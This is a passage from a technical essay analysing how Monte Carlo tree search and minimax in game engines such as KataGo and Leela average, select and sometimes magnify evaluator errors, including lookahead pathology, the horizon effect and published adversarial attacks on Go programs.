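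## What does tree search do to the evaluator's errors?

Search made large disagreements between Leela's paired ratings much rarer. A search can correct a bad estimate by averaging it with many others, or by switching to a different line once deeper estimates contradict it. But switching lines means selecting among estimates, and selection favors overestimates. We have to follow the estimates through a search step by step to see whether it removes errors or magnifies them.

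### One visit of Monte Carlo tree search

At every position on a visit's way down the tree, the engine follows the move c with the highest value of the PUCT formula, which Wu gives for KataGo as

PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average estimate over all positions examined below move c, P(c) is the policy's probability for the move, and N(c) is its number of visits. ΣN is the total visits to all moves from the same position. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as visits to the move increase and grows slowly as visits to the other moves increase.

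This step favours overrated moves, because a move with a higher V(c) gets more visits. The extra visits reach deeper positions, whose estimates may expose the error. An underrated move gets fewer visits, so its error is less likely to be exposed. Suppose the policy gives a move a probability of 10%, and its average is 0.2 below that of the leading move, which takes nearly all the other visits. The formula gives it about 20 of the first 1,600 visits and about 40 of the first 6,400. At the opponent's turns, the engine applies the formula from the opponent's side, so it favours the replies that look worst for itself.

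A move that the search hasn't visited has no average value yet, so Wu's version of KataGo gives it a value slightly lower than that of the position it starts from, by at most 0.2. A later version adjusts this value based on what the search has found so far. According to the KataGo release notes *New Neural Net Architecture!*, the engine now tries new moves more readily when those it has already examined turn out worse than expected.

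At the end of the visit, the evaluation of a new position brings one new error into the tree. The engine then updates the average at every position on the path. Jaldevik (2024), in *General Tree Evaluation for AlphaZero*, writes the update as

Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N

where Q is the old average, v is the new estimate and N is the number of visits including this one. After 99 visits, a new estimate that is too high by 1 raises the average by only 0.01. This step therefore averages errors.

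The selection step affects this average, though, because it determines how many visits each move gets. *Exploration When Everything Looks New* (Vadocz, 2024) gives an equivalent formula, in which a position's value is the average of its moves' values, weighted by visits. Suppose the opponent has three replies, worth 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 to the engine. With equal visits, the average is 0. If the worst reply gets 90% of the visits and the others get 5% each, the average is about −0.43. As visits accumulate, the result moves from a plain average towards the minimum, which minimax search would return.

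When the search ends, the engine makes a final selection, usually the most visited move. Jaldevik shows that this choice converges on the move with the highest average estimate, because the exploration bonus fades. These averages are less noisy than single estimates, but the optimizer's curse applies to them too. KataGo's release notes also mention choosing by lower confidence bound, which is a move's average minus a margin for its uncertainty. Under this rule, a move with a high average from a few erratic estimates loses to a better-tested move with a slightly lower average.

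### Which errors does averaging remove?

Suppose N estimates each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² (r + (1 − r)/N)

To see why, we can split each error into a part that all N estimates share and a part of its own. The shared part has variance rσ², and the separate parts each have variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging divides the variance of the separate parts by N, since they partly cancel. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

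The table gives the standard deviation of the average error, as a multiple of the standard deviation for a single estimate.

| Estimates averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

With a correlation of 0.1, averaging ten thousand estimates reduces the error no more than averaging ten independent ones. Positions below the same move usually share most of their stones or pawns, so we should expect correlations well above zero. The formula is an idealisation, because a real search weights its estimates unequally and uses earlier estimates to choose later positions. But no choice of weights can remove an error that every estimate shares.

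An error shared by the whole tree leaves the moves in the same order, so it does no harm to the choice. The harmful errors are those that the positions below one move share with each other but not with the positions below its rivals. Let r be the correlation between estimates below the same move and q the correlation between estimates below different moves. The difference between the averages of two moves with N estimates each then has error variance

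2σ² (r − q + (1 − r)/N)

For large N, only r − q matters. An engine can therefore misjudge a position badly and still compare its moves well, as long as the same error applies to every move.

KataGo has two features that fit this account. It can evaluate the current position in up to eight orientations, counting rotations and reflections of the board. This reduces errors that depend on the orientation, but not errors that appear in all eight. Since version 1.11, it has also merged positions reached by different orders of moves and searched them once. Two copies of a position have perfectly correlated errors, so evaluating the second copy adds no information. According to the release notes, merging gains between zero and nearly 100 Elo, depending on the hardware and the thinking time. Some of that gain must come just from not repeating work.

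But averaging dilutes correct estimates along with wrong ones. Suppose a move has 1,000 visits and an average of +0.5 when the search finds a reply that wins for the opponent. If every later visit follows that reply and returns −1, the average takes another 500 visits to fall to 0. A minimax search would lower the move's value at once. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises earlier arguments that Monte Carlo tree search tends to misjudge "shallow traps", positions where the opponent has a short forced win.

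KataGo's developers met a similar problem when they ran the search on many processor threads at once. The threads avoid each other's moves, so when there were too many threads, some had to examine poor moves. The values of these moves distorted the averages enough that KataGo missed tactics or played strange moves. According to the notes for version 1.9.0, the developers had mostly fixed this. These distortions could occur even if the evaluator had estimated every poor move correctly.

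### Minimax search selects at every level

Minimax search selects among the evaluator's scores rather than averaging them. Taking the maximum at the engine's turns favours positive errors, and taking the minimum at the opponent's turns favours negative ones, so the two steps introduce biases in opposite directions.

In the earlier example, a chess position has thirty moves that all draw, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.1. If the engine evaluates the positions directly after its own moves, the highest of the thirty estimates averages about +0.20. If it searches one half-move further, to thirty drawing replies to each move, the lowest estimate for each move averages about −0.20, so every move looks bad. The engine then chooses the move with the highest of these thirty minima, which averages about −0.12.

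Both values are further from the truth than an evaluation of the original position without search, which would typically be off by 0.1. But in this example the search makes the choice of move more reliable, because each move's value is now the lowest of thirty estimates, and that minimum varies by only about 0.05 around its average. The bias of −0.20 is the same for every move, so it doesn't affect which one looks best. *Bias and pathology in minimax search* (Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, 2005) is about this kind of bias.

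The bias cancels only if the engine searches every move to the same depth. Strong chess engines don't, because they prune some lines and extend others. In the example, the estimate for a move averages 0 if it is made before the opponent's reply and −0.20 if an equally good move is evaluated after the reply. An engine that compared the two would tend to prefer the line it had examined less. Real errors are partly shared, which makes the bias smaller than in the example.

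Rare large errors go through the same two steps. Suppose 1% of drawn positions look like wins for the engine and another 1% look like losses. A false win survives the opponent's turn only if all thirty replies look like wins, which almost never happens. False losses survive more often because the opponent needs only one, and about 26% of the engine's moves have a reply that falsely appears to refute them. The engine then picks one of its other moves. Two half-moves of search remove both kinds of error here, even if the errors are heavy-tailed, because both players have plenty of adequate moves.

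### How many refutations does the opponent have?

The protection is much weaker when the opponent has only one good reply. Take a lost position in which the engine has 30 moves, each losing to a refutation (a reply that wins for the opponent). The evaluator misjudges the position after any given refutation with probability 1%, and rates it as a win for the engine. If each move has a single refutation and the other replies really do lose for the opponent, a misjudged refutation makes the move look winning. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 30 moves is

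1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

If each move has three refutations and the evaluator misjudges them independently, all three must fail together. That happens to a given move with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and to at least one of the 30 with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01³)^30 ≈ 0.003%

Having three refutations of each move instead of one makes a false win almost nine thousand times rarer, but only if the evaluator's errors on them are independent. If its errors on the three always occur together, the chance of a false win is 26%, the same as with one refutation.

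| Refutations of each move | Misjudgments | Chance that some move looks winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | independent between moves | 26% |
| Three | independent | 0.003% |
| Three | one in ten shared by all three | 3% |
| Three | always shared by all three | 26% |

In the third row, the evaluator misjudges all three refutations together with probability 0.1% and each one separately with probability 0.9%. This small amount of shared error raises the risk a thousandfold. If the error is also shared across all 30 moves, the risk falls to 1%, but an error then makes every move look winning.

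The danger again comes a little earlier, when the engine still has a safe draw and may give it up for this position because it looks won.

The errors are the same size in all four rows. The evaluator makes large errors 1% of the time in each row, so measuring that rate would not show which row applies.

### Can a deeper search be less reliable?

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl separately analysed a family of artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax led to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. In these games, whether a final position is a win or a loss is independent of the results of neighbouring positions.

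We can see how this happens in a game with two moves in every position and no draws. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If a share p of positions at one depth is won for the player to move, the share one half-move earlier is 1 − p². The two shares are equal when p = 0.618, so we assign wins at random to that share of the final positions. Suppose the evaluator misjudges a random 1% of all positions, and the engine searches to some depth before consulting it.

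Consider a lost position, searched one half-move deep. Both of its moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and it looks won if the evaluator misjudges either of them, so the error rate is about 2%. A won position has exactly one winning move in 76% of cases. It then looks lost if the evaluator misjudges the position after that move, which gives an error rate of about 0.76%. (When both moves win, both would have to be misjudged.) With another half-move, won and lost positions swap roles, and the two factors multiply:

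2 × 0.764 ≈ 1.53

Every two half-moves of search therefore raise the error rate by about half.

| Depth in half-moves | Positions misjudged after the search |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.5% |

The result of a deep enough search would carry almost no information about the position. The evaluator is equally accurate at every depth, but a deeper search gives its errors more chances to affect the result.

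### Why engines usually escape

Search affects the same evaluator's errors differently if neighbouring positions have related values. Suppose that only 25% of won positions have a single winning move and that both moves win in the rest. The factor for two half-moves becomes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so every two half-moves of search halve the error rate instead of raising it. The evaluator still misjudges 1% of positions at random, so the change comes entirely from the structure of the game. We can't tell from the shape of the error distribution alone whether searching deeper will help.

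Nguyen and Ramanujan describe two families of model games, from 1983 and 1998, in which giving sibling positions related values was enough to remove the pathology from minimax. They also summarise a 2010 paper in which Nau and colleagues tried to reconcile the competing explanations. Nau and colleagues found the pathology most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that can output only a few values. The pathology wasn't widespread in real games, but they did find it in parts of chess and in some variants of Kalah, a game played with seeds in rows of pits.

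Positions that the search can settle exactly, such as checkmates and tablebase positions, also help because their values have no error. In the two-move game, if the search can settle a share s of the positions at each depth, the factor for two half-moves falls from 1.53 to 1.53 × (1 − s)². When s exceeds about 19%, the factor is below 1 and a deeper search helps.

The evaluator may also be more accurate deeper in the tree, as when Leela evaluated a pawn ending as won only after the decisive checks had begun. In the two-move game, the evaluator's error rate would have to fall by more than about 35% for every two extra half-moves of depth to outweigh the pathology.

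Related values alone probably don't protect chess. With m moves in a position and small errors, the factor is roughly m times the share of won positions that have a single winning move. For the factor to stay below one with 30 moves, that share would have to be below one in 30. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a similar quantity in several samples of about 20,000 positions each, using deep Stockfish searches in place of true values. Their "critical rate" is the fraction of alternative moves that throw away the result, and it was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions. From late in the opening onward, in most positions either almost any move kept the result or almost every alternative lost it.

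These figures probably overstate how easy it is to blunder in chess. The researchers ignored draws and counted only whether Stockfish's score was above or below zero. A move that changes the score from slightly above zero to slightly below it counts as a blunder, even if the game is a draw either way. Still, many positions clearly have few good moves, so the other safeguards must provide part of the protection.

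Shared errors are probably one of them. If the evaluator misjudges either both moves of a lost position or neither, the position looks won 1% of the time instead of 2%. But a won position with two winning moves then looks lost 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. With fully shared errors, search neither accumulates mistakes nor corrects them.

### The pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search can show the same behaviour. They tested UCT, an older version of the method whose selection formula has an exploration bonus but no policy. Their artificial games start from a won position and assign each later position a true value as the tree grows. In a position won for the player to move, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. No move is a mistake when γ = 0, and every position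 has at most one winning move when γ = 1.

For γ = 1, their theorem shows that UCT gets worse with more search if the exploration constant is large enough, even when the evaluator returns the true value of every position. A very large constant makes the engine examine all moves equally, so each move's value is an average over a broad tree. The next table, which follows from their formulas for ten moves per position, gives the share of positions that are won for the engine below a winning move and below a losing move.

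| Half-moves after the engine's move | Below the winning move | Below a losing move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 90.9% |

Three half-moves down, the averages of the two trees are almost identical because most positions in a broad tree lie at its greatest depth. The engine therefore picks between the moves almost at random, even though the evaluator has made no error. The losing move loses because one of the opponent's ten replies refutes it, but the average gives that reply only a tenth of the weight.

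The theorem needs an unrealistically large constant, about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 visits, but Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments also found the pathology at ordinary settings. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and compared the share of correct first moves after 10 visits with the share after up to 100,000. To imitate a real evaluator, they drew each position's estimate at random from the evaluations that Stockfish 13 gives, without search, to won or lost positions. The evaluations of won and lost positions overlap a good deal and don't follow a normal distribution.

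With a critical rate of γ = 1, more search led to worse choices whatever the exploration constant, number of moves or source of the estimates. With γ = 0.9, this happened mostly when positions had many moves and the engine explored widely. With γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared. More search also led to worse choices with minimax, particularly when γ was 0.7 or above. The rough rule for small errors gives a similar boundary. With five moves per position, the share of won positions with a single winning move is γ⁴, and 5γ⁴ exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.67.

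The experiments probably exaggerate the risk for programs like KataGo and Leela. Their policies concentrate the search on a few moves, so the averages contain far fewer irrelevant replies. The artificial games also draw every error independently and keep the critical rate constant, whereas in chess it varies greatly from one position to the next. UCT also showed few signs of the pathology in the older artificial games where it was first found in minimax, although memory limits kept those games small.

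### Treating error as something to estimate

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search passes the network's values up the tree but not their uncertainty, as Vadocz points out. It therefore gives the same weight to an estimate from a bizarre capturing race as to one from a familiar opening position.

KataGo trains its network to predict its own short-term error, so that the search can tell them apart. Růžička (2023), in *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describes the training target as the squared difference between the network's estimate and a weighted average of search results from the same position and the later turns of the game:

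(1 − λ) × (s₀ + λs₁ + λ²s₂ + …), with λ = 5/6

Here s₀ is the search's value for the current position and s₁ is its value one turn later. About half of the weight falls on the current turn and the next three. KataGo then gives visits with a small predicted error more weight in its averages, and it includes the predicted error in its analysis output.

Suppose two estimates have independent errors, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 0.4. The error of their plain average has a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is worse than the better estimate alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, the best choice for independent errors, reduces this to 0.097. This weighting is much the same correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for options with unequal noise.

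The network learns to predict how far its evaluation will be from the search's evaluations over the next few turns, not how far it is from the true value. If the evaluator and the search both misjudge a fortress for thirty moves, their values agree and the network learns to predict a small error. The prediction identifies positions where a tactic is about to change the evaluation, but it misses mistakes that the search also makes.

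KataGo also gives a move a larger exploration bonus, and therefore more visits, when the values it has already found below that move vary widely. The values can vary because the evaluator is erratic or because the position is sharp and the replies really do lead to different results. More visits make sense in either case, but the spread of the values is an imperfect guide to the evaluator's error.

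Růžička tried both ideas in CrazyAra, an open-source engine for chess and for crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. He first tested variance on a simpler problem, repeated choices among 50 options with random rewards, and it helped there but not in the engine. He tried several versions that added the variance or the standard deviation to the formula or multiplied the bonus by it. The unmodified engine came first in every tournament he ran, with limits of 200, 400 and 800 positions per move in both games.

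In the first chess tournament, where the engines searched 200 positions per move, the differences were within the margin of error, but they were clearer in later tournaments. Růžička then played the most promising version, which adds half the variance, against the original. The games started from 614 chess openings and 691 crazyhouse openings, with each engine playing both colours. The modified engine lost again, and the gap seemed to widen as the engines searched more positions.

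The version modelled on KataGo, which multiplies the bonus by the standard deviation, did worst by far, with relative ratings from −217 to −1,079 Elo. Such a large loss suggests a problem with the implementation more than the idea. A move's variance appears to have started at zero in this version and could only change after two visits. As Růžička notes, multiplying by zero cancels the exploration bonus, so the early search relies only on the values found so far. Typical variances were also around 0.05, a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the bonus would have been too small even later. His results show that the method doesn't transfer without careful scaling, but they are weak evidence about how well it works in KataGo.

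The prediction of short-term error was never tested in CrazyAra, because Růžička ran out of time before he could train the network. There is no separate figure for its effect in KataGo either. The release notes attribute a gain of about 75 Elo, equivalent to scoring 61% against the previous version, to the search changes in version 1.9.0, but give no breakdown. Růžička reports that Lan and colleagues succeeded with a related method, training a second network to predict whether further search would change the result. Their program stopped searching early when the network predicted no change, and it played about as well as the original in much less time.

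Vadocz used a more thorough method, Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search, which stores an uncertainty at every position and passes it up the tree along with the value. A move's uncertainty is the average of the standard deviations below it. By the formula for correlated averages, this is right only if the errors are perfectly correlated (r = 1), so the method in effect assumes that averaging over visits removes no error. That is too pessimistic for ordinary noise but safer than assuming independence.

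Vadocz wanted to find unfamiliar positions during training in the board game Tak, but measuring the uncertainty was hard. One popular technique trains a network to copy the output of a second, random network and treats a poor copy as a sign of an unfamiliar position. Even after considerable tuning, it failed to distinguish positions the program had seen from those it had not. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) also uses uncertainty in training, by starting extra lines of play from uncertain positions and combining their results into less noisy labels.

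### Correcting errors that positions share

More visits don't remove errors that the evaluator shares across many positions, but an engine that detects such an error once can correct it in the other positions. Suppose a chess evaluator rates a certain blocked pawn structure at +0.6, and every search below such a position returns about +0.1. The engine could reasonably subtract about 0.5 the next time the structure appears, before searching further.

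Wu was at first sceptical of methods that carry information from one part of the tree to another. In *search algorithm, horizontal communication*, a thread on a Go forum, he agreed that the network repeats a lot of work in different variations. Older programs had avoided this with rules of thumb, such as taking a move that had worked in one variation and trying it in others. But these rules ignore the position, and Wu argued that the network's judgment was so much better that adding them in almost any amount did harm. Another programmer in the thread had tried one such rule in Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, without success.

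Wu later found an exception. In *KataGo v1.7.0 is released*, a post on the same forum, he announced a change to the search worth perhaps 20 to 60 Elo and said it loosely contradicted his earlier view. The next release introduced a correction for bias in the values of subtrees. It compares the evaluator's estimate for a position with the value the search finds below it, and uses the difference to adjust the estimates of similar positions. According to the release notes, the correction gains 20 to 50 Elo for searches of a few thousand visits, equivalent to scoring 53% to 57% against the uncorrected version.

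The gain is modest, but averaging could not have produced it, because the correction acts on errors the estimates share. The correction needs a sensible way to decide which positions are similar. In version 1.16.4, from October 2025, KataGo stopped applying it to positions that follow a pass, because it risked grouping largely unrelated evaluations.

Stockfish has a comparable feature called correction history. Stockfish's developers say that in version 18 it adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. They credit this and other refinements with much better detection of stalemates and evaluation of fortresses. Correction history suits fortresses because the evaluator tends to overrate them for the same reason each time, so a correction found in one line can apply to many others.

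Both corrections depend on the search returning a value somewhere in the tree that differs from the evaluator's, so neither helps if the evaluator gives every position within reach the same wrong value. A person analysing a game with KataGo can sometimes supply the missing line. Version 1.16.4 added an experimental cache of evaluations for this, switched off by default. With it on, the user can play into a variation until the search finds a good move it had missed, then step back to an earlier position, where the search is now far more likely to find that move.

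## Which errors survive a larger search?

A larger search corrects a mistake only if it reaches positions that the evaluator rates correctly. In chess endings with four pieces, Leela usually reached such positions within a few hundred visits. They are much harder to reach in some Go endings, but an exact solver can still find the right move, so we can see what a search does when the evaluator stays wrong.

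### KataGo against an exact solver

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the engine on 22 endgame problems from *Mathematical Go*, by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and can win by half a point, but usually only one or two of the legal moves win. Most of the board is already settled, and the rest is small, separate battles over territory. Strong humans find such positions hard too. Husna's thesis, *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), recounts how Berlekamp set one up, beat a Japanese champion from it, then switched sides and won again.

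The solver works out each battle separately and then compares the best moves from all of them, whereas KataGo evaluates and searches whole boards. Problem C.11 has 29 battles in the version made for the solver. If each battle had only three possible states, the solver would examine 87 local positions, but those states would combine into about 7 × 10^13 positions of the whole board.

The researchers ran KataGo with a strong and a weak network on four sets of positions. The modified problems have the same values as the originals, with safe stones separating the battles. The "perfect games" are positions that arise when the solver plays out nine of the modified problems. The last set comes from simplified versions of C.11. The table gives the share of correct moves, averaged over five runs.

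| Positions | Number | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. On the original and modified problems, the weak network's success rate rose steadily but reached only about 60%. The strong network's rose at first and then declined.

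The decline is weak evidence by itself. With 22 problems, each accounts for 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% over the five runs. The modified problems are equivalent to the originals, so they aren't an independent test. The selection of problems also matters, because Berlekamp and Wolfe composed them so that half a point decides the game. The positions from the perfect games, where KataGo scored 98.3%, often have between four and ten winning moves. Those 126 positions also come from only nine games, and they get easier as each game goes on. Neither percentage measures how often KataGo goes wrong in ordinary endings.

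### Two problems that more visits did not solve

The individual problems are more informative than the averages. In problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. The policy favoured J13, but J13's value dropped as the search went on. F11, a losing move that had started with a low policy probability, then took over, and after 25,600 visits it was getting almost all of the visits. The value of K1 rose and then fell back. KataGo never gave any move a winning chance above 40%, so it rated a won position as a probable loss. On the scale from −1 to 1, it underrated K1 by at least 1.2.

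In the modified version of C.11, KataGo overrated the losing moves instead. Four moves win, and after 1,600 visits KataGo began choosing one of them, P9. In a longer search, P9's value fell and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. The losing moves kept high ratings throughout. Husna and Müller conclude that KataGo could not distinguish winning moves from losing ones in this position.

They connect many of the mistakes to long corridors, narrow strips of territory in which several moves have nearly the same value. The network hasn't learned the exact order of those values, and it often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less. KataGo does this in easier positions too. In 125 of the perfect-game positions, one move clearly gains the most locally. With 100 visits, the strong network played a winning move in 97.6% of them but a move with the largest gain in only 85%. A slightly inferior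 move usually still wins in those positions but usually doesn't in the 22 problems, where misjudging a move by a fraction of a point therefore causes an error close to the maximum on the value scale.

### How a longer search can settle on the wrong move

Averaging does not remove error shared by a whole subtree. Suppose a search gives equal visits to one winning move and one losing move, and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that in 70% of problems, the evaluator's average estimate is 0.2 higher in the winning move's subtree than in the losing move's, while in the other 30%, shared errors make it 0.02 lower.

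| Visits to each move | Winning move 0.2 higher | Winning move 0.02 lower | All problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 49% | 57% |
| 10 | 81% | 46% | 71% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 39% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 19% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.2% | 70% |

Each entry is the share of correct choices. The overall rate rises and then falls, even though the search works correctly. In the misleading problems, a short search is right almost half the time because noise hides the small difference between the moves. A long search reliably detects that difference, which favors the wrong move. This could explain why Husna and Müller's strong network declined, but so could chance.

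In a real search, the averages also change with depth, as they did for K1 and P9. With enough visits, the search would reach the end of the game and find the right answer. But when many battles remain, it has to work through how they combine, and 102,400 visits cover very few of the combinations.

### Parity, and moves the search never examines

An evaluator can also fail because the result depends on something that is hard for neural networks to learn. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule determines the winner under perfect play. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. The player to move therefore loses with heaps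 of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) but wins with heaps of 1, 2 and 4 (001, 010 and 100).

Who is winning at Nim depends on every heap. If we cover one heap, the rest of the board gives no indication of who is winning, whereas a partly covered chess or Go board still gives a good one. Zhou and Riis's program became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards its value estimates were no better than guesses, so search added no information until it reached the end of the game.

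The Go problems lie somewhere in between. They are also sums of separate local games, but each local game is worth some number of points, so an evaluator that roughly adds up the points will usually predict the right winner. It becomes unreliable when the total is within half a point of changing the result.

Zhou and Riis also examined several chess positions with Leela. One was a mate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice. Leela's policy gave the sacrifice a probability of only 16%, but search found the mate after examining 15 positions. Another position used pawns to imitate a small game of Nim, and the policy put 50.4% on a losing move. But the evaluator rated the winning move far higher than the losing one, and search corrected the policy within a few positions.

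In a position from one of its own games against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five for White even after searching more than a million positions. Without search, the evaluator rated the first move of the mate at 0.27, close to the 0.29 it gave the policy's favourite move. Zhou and Riis blame the policy for guiding the search badly, and note that a conventional chess engine would find such a mate almost instantly. The policy gave the first move a probability of 16.5%, which should be enough for the search to explore it, so the search probably neglected a later move in the line. This single position doesn't show how often Leela has such blind spots.

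A search can go a long time without visiting a good move. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% or 0.008%. If an unvisited move starts 0.2 below the leading one, then by the selection formula in Wu's paper these moves would get their first visit after roughly 27,000, 370,000 and 5 million visits. The evaluator may well rate the position after such a move correctly, but the search doesn't run it on that position until the first visit.

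### The horizon effect

Suppose a chess engine searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose a rook on the sixth. If it gives up a pawn in a way that forces the opponent to reply, it postpones the loss of the rook to the eighth half-move, which is beyond its search. The engine then counts only the loss of the pawn, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice and may give up another. It can lose several pawns this way and still lose the rook. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and it has been a problem since the earliest chess programs.

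The effect is a form of selection for overestimates. When every move loses, all the true values are −1, so the move with the highest estimate has the largest error. The search therefore favors moves after which the evaluator misses the loss. This does harm when the opponent might have made a mistake after a different move, or when the engine chose the position a few moves earlier because the evaluator was already missing the loss.

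A larger search corrects an ordinary horizon error, since delaying moves eventually run out. Five delaying moves and the replies to them push the loss back by ten half-moves. An engine that follows an average of 1.5 moves per position, like Stockfish in a deep search, then has to examine about 58 times as many positions to reach the loss. The error would disappear at that depth if the evaluator rated the final position correctly.

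Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but it can still miss a collapse if most of the positions it averages come before it. A reader's comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about attacks on Go programs, suggested that some of these attacks work this way. The loss would lie so far ahead that the network doesn't detect it, and the critical moves would look so poor that the search seldom tries them. Nobody in that discussion tested the idea.

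### What adversarial opponents reveal

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Amateurs can beat the program, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 128 visits a move.

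The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and changed its assessment only shortly before the capture, often only one move before. The 99% estimate may have been correct under perfect play early in the game, if KataGo made the losing mistakes later, but just before the capture it was almost certainly wrong, by nearly 2 on the value scale.

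The error also persisted through very long searches. With ten million visits a move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games (with so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%). So about 2,400 times as much search reduced the attacker's win rate by only a quarter. In contrast, eight times as much search made differences above 0.25 between Leela's paired ratings less than a sixth as common. The programs and measurements differ, but these results suggest that the ring positions contain a different sort of error from most of Leela's.

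The ring stays on the board in every variation that the search examines, so an evaluator that misjudges rings misjudges the whole subtree. By the time the search reaches the capture, it may be too late to save the group. KataGo's developer proposed that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. The error is large, shared across variations, and found in a recognisable region of positions, which makes it one of the clearest extremal effects in either game.

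### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the training games from ring positions. Later networks defended well against the original attack. Training on these positions thus reduced an error that a larger search had largely failed to reduce.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this defence and two others. The second defence alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

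| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
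| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The separately trained ring attack almost stopped working when the defender searched eight times as much. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, also weakened with more visits. Other ring attacks still won about half their games or more at 65,536 visits. Some errors that remain after the defences can therefore be corrected by more search, while others persist, sometimes in the same network.

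The differences between the rings look minor to a human, but a network that had learned to handle one kind often failed on the next. The transformer failed too, so convolution is unlikely to be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely remaining explanation. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they think training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

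### Why self-play hardly registers these errors

An evaluator can have a very low error rate in self-play and still make mistakes like these. Suppose one self-play game in 10,000 contains a dangerous ring, and the network misjudges 30 of that game's 200 positions as badly as possible. Those positions make up 0.0015% of the total and add about 0.00006 to the average squared error. By comparison, AlphaGo's value network had an average squared error of 0.234. But an opponent who can create a dangerous ring in almost every game will encounter the error in almost every game.

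Self-play may also reinforce the mistake. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither side attacks it, and the game's result then supports the wrong rating. KataGo's documentation describes a similar loop for moves. If the search consistently undervalues a tactic, the training games avoid it, and the policy's probability for the move can fall almost to zero. KataGo adds random noise and flattens the policy slightly during training to counteract this.

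Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the starting position, perhaps by steering towards positions it understands, while an "expert" plays correctly in every position that can arise. Their example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, after which every move takes a whole heap and neither player can change the result. A program can memorise that opening move and always win. To play well after some of the single counters have been taken, it would have to know whether an odd or even number remains.

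Match results can hide the difference in other games too. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The study trained only one such opponent per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### How much do these cases matter?

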